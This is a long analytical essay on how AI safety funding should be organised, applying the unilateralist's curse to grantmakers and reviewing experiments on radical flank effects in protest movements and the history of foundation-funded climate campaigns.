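Funders can also correct for the curse without talking to one another. Each supposes that she is the only one willing to pay and concludes that her estimate is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far she should raise her bar when projects' true values vary around zero about as much as the estimates err. With two funders, each should pay only if her estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. If all five funders in the example set their bar at 1, the chance that somebody backs the harmful project would fall from 58% to 11%.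 If only one of them did, it would fall only to 51%. The calculation also requires each funder to know how many others there are and how badly they all tend to err, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do it.

Their last suggestion is to let the group decide what its members do, even if members don't change their minds. Members could follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following February. Choosing who votes is difficult. For example, a vote among funders able to support protests would leave out any foundation that decided long ago that protests were a bad idea and never hired anyone who understood them.

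The simplest rule of this kind is that the tallest person in the group decides. This removes the unilateralist's curse, because only one estimate counts and that estimate is no more likely to be too high than too low. The case for a dominant funder has the same form, with size measured in dollars instead of height. But Bostrom and colleagues find the rule unattractive, partly because it doesn't protect the group from the tallest member's mistakes.

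### One funder against a vote of five

In the example, one funder wrongly rejects 16% of projects worth +1 and wrongly backs 16% of projects worth −1. The table compares several ways of deciding. Its last two columns show the total value each gets from 100 projects when half are worth −1 and when a quarter are, with the rest worth +1. Perfect judgment would score 50 and 75.

| Who decides | Backs a project worth −1 | Misses a project worth +1 | Total if half are harmful | Total if a quarter are harmful |
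| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One funder | 16% | 16% | 34 | 59 |
| Any one of five | 58% | under 0.1% | 21 | 61 |
| Any one of five, each with a bar of 1 | 11% | 3% | 43 | 70 |
| Any two of five | 18% | 0.3% | 41 | 70 |
| A majority of five | 3% | 3% | 47 | 72 |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 58% | 21 | 32 |

If half of the projects are harmful, a single funder does much better than five who act separately. If a quarter are harmful, the five do slightly better, because they miss almost none of the good projects. The two arrangements do equally well when about 27% are harmful. So the unilateralist's curse alone isn't enough to conclude that one funder is better, even in the model that best suits the argument. That also depends on what share of projects are harmful and how much damage they do.

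A majority vote beats both arrangements in every case. Even requiring just two funders to approve a project keeps the risk of backing the harmful one almost as low as it is with a single funder, and hardly any good projects are missed.

A defender of centralized judgment can answer that one organization can hold the vote internally. Its staff can share private doubts about an applicant that they would never share with another foundation, and they don't have to find out who else is considering the project. If Coefficient polled five of its grantmakers and their errors were independent, it would do as well as five funders voting. But if each of the five could approve grants alone, the unilateralist's curse would reappear inside the organization.

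### Judges who make the same mistakes

The vote works so well because its members err independently, and AI safety grantmakers probably don't. Many of them learned the job within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They have read many of the same arguments and often know one another. A vote won't help if all five are too hopeful about a project for the same reason.

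The next table gives the chance of backing the project worth −1 when each funder's error is split into a part that all five share and a part of her own. The error's overall size stays the same.

| Share of the error variance in common | One funder | At least one of five | Majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| Half | 16% | 41% | 11% |
| Four-fifths | 16% | 30% | 14% |
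| All | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared beliefs weaken the curse, because five like-minded funders behave more like one. They also weaken the remedy of majority voting, which is barely better than a single funder's judgment when four-fifths of the variance is shared. This weakens the case for simply adding funders, and even more the case for an internal vote, since people in one office probably share more of their errors than people in different foundations.

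Separate funds can have many of the same people involved. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund and Max Daniel chaired a sister fund while both also worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). Claire Zabel supervised both there and advised EA Funds, the funds' parent organization, on its strategy. After another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, shut down, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both became keener on having a visibly independent grantmaker.

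Deference, like overlapping staff, can leave an applicant with several possible funders but only one judgment. *EA is vetting constrained*, an older post based on personal impressions, describes a start-up that approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its answer and said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that if people had always followed their principle of conformity, the world might not be better off, because much of what now counts as progress began with dissidents whose peers disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle.

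Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They add that the unilateralist's curse may have done good by offsetting other pressures, such as excessive respect for authority. Their principle is therefore useful only where people act alone too readily. A field in which three of four grantmakers wait for the fourth may have too little independent action.

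### When one refusal is enough

The curse reverses when a project needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic person then decides and too few good projects go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the first table, requiring all five funders to agree misses 58% of good projects, the same rate at which five separate funders back bad ones.

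A dominant funder can be a spoiler without meaning to. If a campaign needs $20 million and nobody else can supply it, Coefficient vetoes the campaign by refusing to fund it. Under the principle of conformity, Coefficient should then refuse less often than its own estimate suggests. A paper that people cite in favor of centralized funding therefore also contains an argument for restraint by the central funder.

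Coefficient's grants may also need approval from Good Ventures, which supplies most of its money. In a reply to lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a commenter recalled that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, and implied that this could no longer be assumed. If both organizations must approve a grant and they judge it independently, the chance of backing the project worth −1 falls from 16% to 2.5%, but the chance of missing the project worth +1 rises from 16% to 29%.

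### The tactics most exposed to the curse

The curse does serious damage only when the harm falls on others and is hard to reverse, so it matters little for many grants. If a policy institute writes a report that nobody reads, its funder has wasted some money but other groups have lost nothing. In 1859, by contrast, a grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia to hunt, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one of them to cause the harm. Bostrom and colleagues note that a milder form of the problem remains when people can undo a project, because undoing it costs money and the damage may come before anyone notices.

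Sorting AI safety tactics by how hard they are to undo doesn't separate insiders from outsiders. A fellowship that places staff in government is easy to end. A permitted march that goes badly may embarrass other groups for a few weeks, and officials' wariness after a blockade may fade too. Some insider work could do harm that lasts much longer. A flawed law is hard to repeal, and nobody can take back a published analysis that helps AI companies move faster. In the late 1970s, the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and printed it because they believed secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Researchers who wanted to help could make a similar decision about AI.

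A funder has to consider the worst result of each tactic as well as the usual one. *Counterproductive Altruism* argues that a class of projects can do harm on balance even if almost all of them do good. For instance, if 95 of 100 campaigns are worth +1 each and the other five are worth −30 each, the average is −0.55. A funder who looked only at typical campaigns would keep paying for them. The post also argues that preventing a disastrous project can do as much good as running an excellent one. This is the best reason for a dominant funder to actively discourage some tactics.

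A central funder can also stop only projects that need its money. A sit-in needs a few willing people and perhaps a lawyer, so Coefficient's refusal to fund one doesn't reduce the number of protesters in San Francisco who could start one. A national advertising campaign or a push for a particular bill costs millions, so a dominant funder can prevent it. The unilateralist's curse therefore gives a dominant funder the strongest reason for caution about expensive projects with lasting effects on everyone else, and relatively little reason for caution about protests that would happen anyway.

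A funder can move fast and tolerate mistakes when the harm would be small or easy to undo. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports an initial $10 million grant for an institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation. That speed seems reasonable for an institute of mathematicians, but 12 days would be much too short to decide whether to fund a $10 million campaign to pass a law.

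### Zabel and Lewars on AI safety grants

In 2023 a new network offered to show applications to more than 50 funders. Its organizer told rejected applicants that even the best funders make mistakes, and that an applicant needs only a handful of funders to say yes. Zabel, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, agreed that funders make mistakes but pointed out that a harmful project could also find a backer if it applied to enough of them. A substantial fraction of the rejected applications she had seen, though "certainly very far from all", seemed to her likely to do harm on balance, rather than just too weak to fund.

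Few people see as many rejected applications as Zabel, a grantmaker at the largest funder, so her view deserves weight. But she could report only how the projects looked to her. If a quarter of applications are worth −1 and the rest +1, and a funder errs as in the example, then 36% of the projects that look harmful to it are actually good. The true share among Zabel's rejections could be higher or lower, and this is hard to check because most rejected projects never happen.

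The network's organizer replied that these donors were already giving separately, so a shared list where they could discuss their worries might reduce the curse. Other critics said that people had used the argument to concentrate decisions in Open Philanthropy and groups close to it. One of them pointed to Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI. If that support sped up dangerous AI development, as the critic evidently thought, then a central funder made the kind of shared, lasting mistake that centralization was supposed to prevent.

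In July 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argued that two organizations the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as big. He called the unilateralist's curse a real and serious danger, particularly in AI safety, but thought it supported having a handful of large, professional funders instead of hundreds. He expected fewer than 15 funders of comparable size. He wrote that funders who consult each other would hardly be acting unilaterally, whereas a lone funder has no peer to check it and so "can never be talked down". Lewars disclosed that he runs an advisory firm and a fund that could gain from such a change.

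The model supports his preference for two Coefficients. If half of all projects are harmful, two funders acting separately do exactly as well as one, because they back more bad projects but miss fewer good ones, and the two effects cancel out. If fewer than half are harmful, two do better. If they pool their evidence and act on the average of their estimates, each kind of mistake falls from 16% for a single funder to 8%. With fifteen funders acting separately, at least one would back a project worth −1 about 93% of the time, so his argument for that many depends on their sharing evidence. It also depends on their hiring from different circles, or they will persuade one another to make the same mistakes.

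Lewars got one detail wrong when he wrote that none of the original paper's remedies gives power to a single decision-maker. The rule that the tallest person decides does so. He could have said instead that Bostrom and colleagues considered that rule and preferred others.

### Grants that the funder itself expects to do harm

The unilateralist's curse concerns many funders acting separately. A single funder that diversifies its tactics still makes every grant itself, so adding another tactic doesn't add anyone who can overrule its judgment. The funder may be wrong about campaigns, but funding policy research as well doesn't make that more likely.

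In the earlier square-root example, the 31 that went to outsiders paid for work that was less likely to succeed but still worth something on average, and the curse gives no reason to refuse such a grant. But splitting the budget doesn't help when the funder expects the work to do harm on balance. A grant with a 40% chance of being worth +5 and a 60% chance of being worth −4 has an expected value of −0.4, whether or not the budget is split. Spillovers can also make a campaign that looks useful harmful on balance, as in the earlier example where insider work suddenly lost about a quarter of its value.

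A funder that followed the principle of conformity would sometimes pay for work that its own staff expected to do harm. Suppose Coefficient's staff put the value of an advertising campaign at −0.5, while four equally well-informed funders put it at +0.5 on average but couldn't afford to pay for it. If all five err independently, the best joint estimate is +0.3, and by refusing, Coefficient alone would block a campaign that the joint estimate favors. The staff would have good reason to defer on the advertising, which they could stop after a few months, but to ask for much stronger evidence before deferring on a bill that might stay in force for decades.

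## Experiments on how radical groups affect moderate ones

In the square-root example, campaigners stopped being worth funding once they cut the value of insider work by about a quarter. Whether real campaigns do anything like that is a factual question. Sociologists have studied a related one since the 1980s, which is how a movement's radical wing changes support for its moderate wing, for better or worse. This change is called the radical flank effect.

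Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect," studied donations to seven major American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). According to Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, he found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP because more radical groups existed. He counted Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radicals, so "radical" is a relative term. Donation records also leave it unclear whether donors were reacting to the radicals or some groups turned radical because the moderates were getting all the attention. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

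### Experiments on AI

A search found no experiments on AI protests or on campaigns to pause AI development. When the first AI protests took place in 2023, nobody had done significant research on whether such protests work, according to *Go Mobilize*, an essay that looks for lessons for AI groups in the European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s.

Researchers have tested arguments about AI instead. In July and August 2026 the firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message while they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one storyline in favor of safety guardrails worked with conservative and liberal men and women. The storyline starts with present harms such as lost jobs, moves on to the Hugging Face breach, and ends with future dangers. *Why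 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of several texts, including an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

The largest shift came at a Harvard book talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and that people who already knew the subject changed their views least. But people who choose to attend a talk on human extinction aren't typical, and a survey taken as they leave can't show whether the change lasted.

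None of these studies showed people a protest, let alone two groups with different tactics. The evidence on flank effects comes from other movements, mostly climate activism. Climate activism is a fair comparison for disruptive tactics, since UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens Stop AI's approach to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

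A radical group usually has both radical demands and radical tactics, so it is hard to tell which people are reacting to. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) varied the two separately in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans, an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about an animal rights group. Depending on the version they read, the group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or for people to stop using animals altogether. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, poured blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence.

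Everyone then read the same description of another group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches. They rated their support for this group. The second experiment repeated this with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, while the moderate group lobbied governments, organized petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

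In both experiments, people supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale for animal rights and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale for climate. Each gain is small, about 0.14 standard deviations. With one person picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

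Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect, in which a group that lobbies and marches looks reasonable next to people who throw bottles at cars. Participants in the climate experiment rated the moderate group's tactics 14.9 out of 100 for radicalness when the other group was violent and 19.1 when it was peaceful. They also said they were more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions when the other group was violent. The effect was much the same for Republicans and Democrats.

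In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Radical tactics could still help a movement overall, since one radical group might make several moderate ones look reasonable at once.

Radical demands alone had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people treat a group's actions as better evidence about it than its mission statement. The table shows average support for the moderate group in each version.

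| Cause and the other group's demands | Other group peaceful | Other group uses radical tactics | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal rights, moderate demands | 4.90 | 5.32 | 0.42 |
| Animal rights, radical demands | 5.12 | 5.17 | 0.05 |
| Climate, moderate demands | 68.4 | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| Climate, radical demands | 70.2 | 72.8 | 2.6 |

People who blockade an AI company probably want it to stop what it is doing, so the rows with radical demands are the closer match. One of the gains in those rows is an eighth as large as its counterpart with moderate demands, and the other is half as large. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but both are in the same direction, and a funder may be expecting too much if it counts on a benefit of 0.14 standard deviations from a group like Stop AI.

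The radical tactics in both experiments also included violence or advocating it, which no one proposes to fund. A sit-in is much milder, and these results don't show whether it would produce any contrast. Both experiments compared a radical group with a second peaceful group, never with no group at all. The results therefore bear on what happens when an existing group changes its tactics, which is a slightly different question from whether to start a radical one.

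Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favors a contrast, because people read about the two groups one after the other. If some weeks passed in between, readers might blur the groups together. Opponents might also try to present them as one, which nobody in the experiments did. There was also a hint of guilt by association in the climate data. Participants who read about radical tactics believed that other people backed the moderate group, and once the analysis controlled for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

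### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Researchers have also tested the effect of a real campaign, so participants did not have to imagine the groups. Just Stop Oil, which wanted Britain to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, blocked the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022 by climbing its overhead gantries. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Brent Simpson also led the 2022 experiments, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

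In the survey, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more over the fortnight also showed larger increases in support for Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and in how strongly they identified with it (p = 0.004).

Most of the rise probably had another cause. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures are in the survey's own units, the blockade accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06 rise in average support, or roughly a third. That third would be a little under one person in a hundred. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) likewise say in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that surveys around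 real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent".

Even the third may be too generous. The COP27 climate summit ran from 6 to 18 November, and people who followed the news closely then would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to environmental groups for reasons unrelated to it. Social Change Lab replies that growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which the summit should also have raised. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the summit. The first survey also named both groups, which may have prompted people to compare them.

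Support for climate policies rose overall, but no faster among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. If anything, the link was slightly negative (p = 0.19). As people heard more about the blockades, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more supportive of climate policies, while others tended to become less supportive. Social Change Lab calls this polarization weak, and it is not statistically significant when measured by changes over the fortnight.

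### Studies that found backlash

The largest of these experiments, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (Fuller et al., 2025), found that reading about extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. A representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement, and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These declines were larger for more extreme actions.

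The French result conflicts with Simpson and colleagues' on the point that matters most to a funder, whether radical tactics make moderate groups look better. The French sample was almost three times as large as Simpson's two combined. One possible explanation is that the activists in Simpson's experiments behaved worse. They threw stones at people's cars, while those in the French study went no further than damaging infrastructure, and milder offences may not make other groups look better. If so, occupying an office would harm the cause without helping moderate groups. Of the tactics in the French study, the office occupation most resembles a sit-in at an AI company's entrance.

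Two of Simpson's co-authors, Feinberg and Willer, had already found that extreme protests can backfire. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments they ran with Chloe Kovacheff on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme protests made people identify less with each cause. A related paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, reports the same pattern in three experiments, one of them on Black Lives Matter. These results are compatible with Feinberg and Willer's work with Simpson if a group that alienates people loses support itself but increases support for more moderate groups.

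Other studies found that disruptive tactics hurt the activists' image but not their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and the other with 511 British adults. Participants read about either a rally with placards or activists who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. They disliked the second group more, but Nylund found no evidence that its tactics hurt the wider climate movement. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found that people viewed mass obstruction negatively, but that it had no significant effect on support for the climate cause.

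People overstate how much disruptive protests reduce their support for a cause. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of Americans surveyed said that such protests reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13% said that they raised it. But when the researchers reminded some respondents of disruptive protests before asking about climate change, their beliefs did not differ from those of the other respondents. A funder should therefore discount polls in which people say that blockades put them off.

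Most experiments use invented groups and a single style of action. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt and colleagues) instead used 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests, giving more weight to widely read ones. It compared 2,573 adults who had each just read one of the articles with 649 who hadn't. In the preliminary results, readers were more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems. Their support for three climate policies was 3% higher (from a baseline of 47%), but 5% fewer of them called themselves environmentalists (from a baseline of 54%). Concern about climate change and intentions to act didn't measurably change.

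Real protest coverage slightly raised support for the policies in Britain, while invented protests lowered it in France. The British result is closer to how people encounter protests in practice, through articles they might have read anyway, but it is preliminary and doesn't measure support for any moderate group. The fall in people calling themselves environmentalists may be a warning for AI safety, where volunteers and officials have to be willing to be seen as part of the movement.

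### How long the effects last

Researchers usually question participants in experiments within minutes, but Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) followed the German press over several years in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*. They compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads and vandalized property, with coverage of Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorized marches. They used a language model to rate how favorable 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments were toward Fridays for Future.

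Over 30 days, the radical group helped the moderate one indirectly. Ten extra articles about Last Generation barely changed how friendly the press was to Fridays for Future, while ten extra articles about Fridays for Future itself made the press less friendly to it. Mayrhofer and colleagues interpret the decline as fatigue with Fridays for Future, which coverage of Last Generation didn't add to.

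On the left-leaning site, ten more articles on Last Generation raised the odds of a more favorable comment about Fridays for Future by 7%, while on the right-leaning site they lowered the odds by 5%. The short-term gains disappeared over the longer run, and left-leaning commenters' views of Fridays for Future improved only half as fast with coverage of Last Generation as with coverage of Fridays for Future itself. Newspapers don't choose their stories at random, so other events could explain some of these results, and people who comment on news sites are not typical readers.

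The political split may matter less for AI, at least for now. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. Without settled camps, there is no hostile half of the public whose opinion a protest would confirm. But blockades could help divide the public, and the Just Stop Oil survey found hints of that. A funder that needs votes from both American parties would have more to lose from a split than a climate group whose opponents had already made up their minds.

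### The likely size of the spillover

The results suggest that nonviolent sit-ins and blockades raise the average rating of moderate campaign groups by between zero and about 5%, and any gain probably lasts weeks. The upper figure comes from Simpson and colleagues, who studied violent activists, and the lower one comes from research in France. The disruptive group loses support almost everywhere, and the evidence on support for policies is mixed.

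Lawful marches and advertising are harder to judge. Most of these studies used a march as the mild comparison tactic, so they show that marches do less damage than blockades, but they provide little evidence on whether marches help or hurt policy researchers. None of the studies tested advertising for a cause.

A generous assumption is that a 5% change in a moderate group's rating changes the value of insider work by 5%. The best split in the square-root example returns 7.2. A 5% gain in the value of insider work raises that to 7.5, and a 5% loss lowers it to 7.0, while backing insiders alone returns 6.0. Public opinion would have to turn against insiders about five times as strongly, a 25% loss, before funding outsiders stopped being worthwhile.

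### Officials, companies and shared donors

However, the loss that insiders fear has little to do with average ratings. A policy institute suffers if a dozen committee staff stop returning its calls, and the participants in these experiments were voters, students and online survey workers. Officials might react more strongly than voters because protesters block their buildings, or less strongly because they have seen many protests. Company staff might also react more or less strongly than voters, and a survey of 8,001 French citizens can't settle how either group would react.

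The moderate groups in these studies aren't insiders. Friends of the Earth campaigns in public, and the invented climate group both lobbied and demonstrated. Their closest equivalents in AI are PauseAI and ControlAI, which would be the most likely to gain if Stop AI's sit-ins have a positive flank effect. Redwood Research would gain little from being more popular, because its influence depends on AI companies asking for its help.

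Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which AI chatbots got people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. How far the chatbots changed attitudes didn't predict how far they changed behavior. Protest may differ from AI persuasion, but the flank experiments measured only what people thought or intended. Haines's donation records are better on this point because they show what people gave.

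Radical tactics may affect a new cause differently from an established one. By the time of the M25 blockade, 87% of people in the survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was a familiar name. Social Change Lab thinks the positive effect on moderate groups may be strongest in large movements, where people can tell the radical and moderate groups apart. Few voters could name an AI safety group, so someone who first encounters the subject at a blocked entrance may think the protesters are the whole movement.

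A new cause may also have more to gain from attention. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. When that many people already agree, making them care more about the issue is more useful than persuading the rest. In the British trial, reading about disruption made people more likely to rank the environment among the country's top problems.

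The largest gap for a dominant funder is that none of these experiments varied who funded the groups. Participants all read about groups with no visible financial connection. Real radical groups often have their own backers. Berglund and colleagues note that the Climate Emergency Fund, an American donor, has partly financed many groups like Just Stop Oil. The M25 survey is therefore probably weak evidence about a case where one foundation supports both wings.

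Opponents would look for such a connection. Berglund and colleagues found that the British government and right-leaning newspapers tried to tie Just Stop Oil to the Labour Party, and that the *Daily Mail* used "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles mentioning the group. If a database showed Coefficient funding both a policy institute and a blockade, opponents could easily link the two, and the blockade could discredit the institute instead of making it look moderate by comparison.

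Simpson's design could test this by adding one sentence that tells half of the participants that the same foundation funds both groups. Detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations would take about 800 people in each half, which any of the main AI safety funders could afford. Congressional staff would be better subjects than online workers, but too few of them are willing to fill in surveys, so a study of them would have to look for a larger effect or rely on interviews.

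## Other movements in which a few funders chose the strategy

The best evidence on concentrated funding comes from past campaigns, because no experiment has varied who pays for a campaign. In three American campaigns, on climate change, same-sex marriage and smoking, a few foundations supplied much of the philanthropic money and backed a common strategy. The climate campaign failed to pass its main bill, the marriage campaign won nationwide, and the tobacco campaign split over a deal with the cigarette companies.

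### Climate change and the cap-and-trade bill

In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation and several other large foundations hired California Environmental Associates to work out how philanthropy could do the most about global warming. The firm consulted more than 150 experts and published its plan as *Design to Win* (2007). Its leading recommendation was a strong cap-and-trade policy in the United States and Europe, along with a binding international agreement. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions, and companies buy and sell permits to emit within the limit. The plan called for American philanthropists to raise their spending on such strategies from $210 million in 2007 to more than $600 million a year. It devoted two sentences in roughly 50 pages to communication and public opinion.

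Hewlett followed the plan with a $500 million commitment to help create ClimateWorks, a foundation that passes money on to other groups. This was the largest single grant in Hewlett's history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*. *Climate Shift* (2011), by the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, examined 1,248 grants that nine foundations aligned with the plan made between 2008 and 2010. The grants totaled $368 million, or perhaps $560 million allowing for missing records. Half of the $368 million went to 25 organizations, 14 of them prominent supporters of cap and trade. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, received the most, at $34.7 million. Grants that explicitly covered cap and trade came to only $39 million, but Nisbet thinks the true figure was much higher because many grants mentioned only climate or clean energy policy.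 Almost all the leading recipients were national groups that specialized in legal and policy analysis and negotiation, and very few grants paid for grassroots organizing.

Each foundation chose its own grants, and the plan carried a disclaimer that its views were the consultants' own. But the same people worked on several parts of the effort. Hal Harvey, for example, founded the Energy Foundation, one of the nine. He then ran Hewlett's environment program, helped steer the plan, became head of ClimateWorks and sat on the board of the Bipartisan Policy Center. Funders with this much in common may provide little more independent judgment than a single funder.

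Critics had complained for years that the Energy Foundation, through which several large donors made their climate grants, ran a "one track" operation. They alleged that it warned grantees who questioned its goals that they might lose their funding. But the critics may have exaggerated how uniform the funding was. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) cites Delfin and Tang, who found that these foundations supported local activists as well as centrist national groups.

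The US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental organizations, was the main force behind cap-and-trade legislation in Congress. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) explains that the coalition needed Republican votes, which it expected its business members to deliver, because Democrats from fossil-fuel states reliably opposed carbon controls. The House passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 to 212. Conservative activists in the new Tea Party movement then protested at politicians' local meetings, Republican senators withdrew their support, and in July 2010 Senate leaders gave up on finding the 60 votes they needed.

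In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist who had studied the Tea Party, blamed the failure of the cap-and-trade bill on a strategy of bargaining among insiders. She argued that the coalition lacked the organized support around the country and the understanding of the Republican Party that it needed. Reformers would have to build networks beyond "friendly Congressional offices, comfy board rooms, and posh retreats". Environmentalists usually gave her two other explanations, the recession and a lack of leadership from President Obama. She observed that these contradict each other, since the first implies that the bill could never have passed and the second that it nearly did. She also pointed out that health care reform, whose campaign had invested more in political organization, passed in the same Congress during the same recession.

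Her comparison with health care is the strongest part of her case, but it has a gap. Health reform passed the Senate with 60 Democratic votes and no Republican ones. The climate bill couldn't pass that way, because some Democratic senators came from coal and oil states. Organizing might have changed a few of their minds, but nobody can show that it would have. The bill could have fallen short of 60 votes in 2010 with either insider or outsider work.

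The climate campaigner Bill McKibben called her report "a real service", according to DeSmog's *Harvard Report Sets Path Towards US Climate Change Law* (2013). The blogger Joe Romm attacked it, and Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that her main target was Republican extremism, not the environmental groups. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agreed with her about the Republicans but noted that most journalists and politicians had also failed to foresee the Tea Party. The funders can fairly cite this in defense of their competence, but it does little to justify concentrating on one approach, because surprises are the main reason to keep others in reserve. Grist's *Beyond baby steps* also objected that a bill modest enough to pass might have done too little about global warming to be worth winning.

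Nisbet's data also weaken the claim that foundations lost the bill by choosing insiders. Foundation grants made up only about 15% of the revenue of most large environmental groups, so these groups had plenty of other money for organizing. Supporters also campaigned publicly. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection spent $34 million on advertising in 2009, and another coalition employed more than 200 field organizers. Gore had promised to spend about $100 million a year, and a pro-coal group used that figure to persuade its members to give more. The group spent $31 million on advertising, so announcing a large outsider campaign probably helped the other side.

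Tax law was also a constraint. Environmental groups spent an estimated $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, while their opponents spent an estimated $259 million. But only 19% of the environmentalists' money (roughly $75 million) could be spent on lobbying without limit, compared with about two-thirds of their opponents' (roughly $173 million). Foundations could not have closed this gap just by giving the same charitable dollars to different groups.

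Groups that dissented got most of their money elsewhere. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth declined to support cap and trade and kept campaigning on climate change, though groups like them were far less likely to receive foundation grants. After 2010, foundations outside the original alliance paid for some alternatives. Bloomberg and MacArthur gave $35 million to the Sierra Club's campaign against coal power, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund became the main foundation supporter of McKibben's group, 350.org. Coal plants closed, but cheap natural gas was making the older ones uneconomic anyway.

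Funders shifted less toward outsiders than the talk at the time suggested. Nisbet's later study covers 2,502 grants, worth $557 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. He writes that 20 organizations received more than half of the money, but by his own totals they received 41%, down from 46% for the 20 largest recipients in 2008–2010. Grants for mobilizing the public came to about $43 million, or 8%, and about three-fifths of that went to the Nature Conservancy and a coordinating body for the big national groups. Nisbet also thinks that the campaigns against pipelines and gas drilling probably deepened the partisan divide, a cost of diversifying that Skocpol's argument leaves out.

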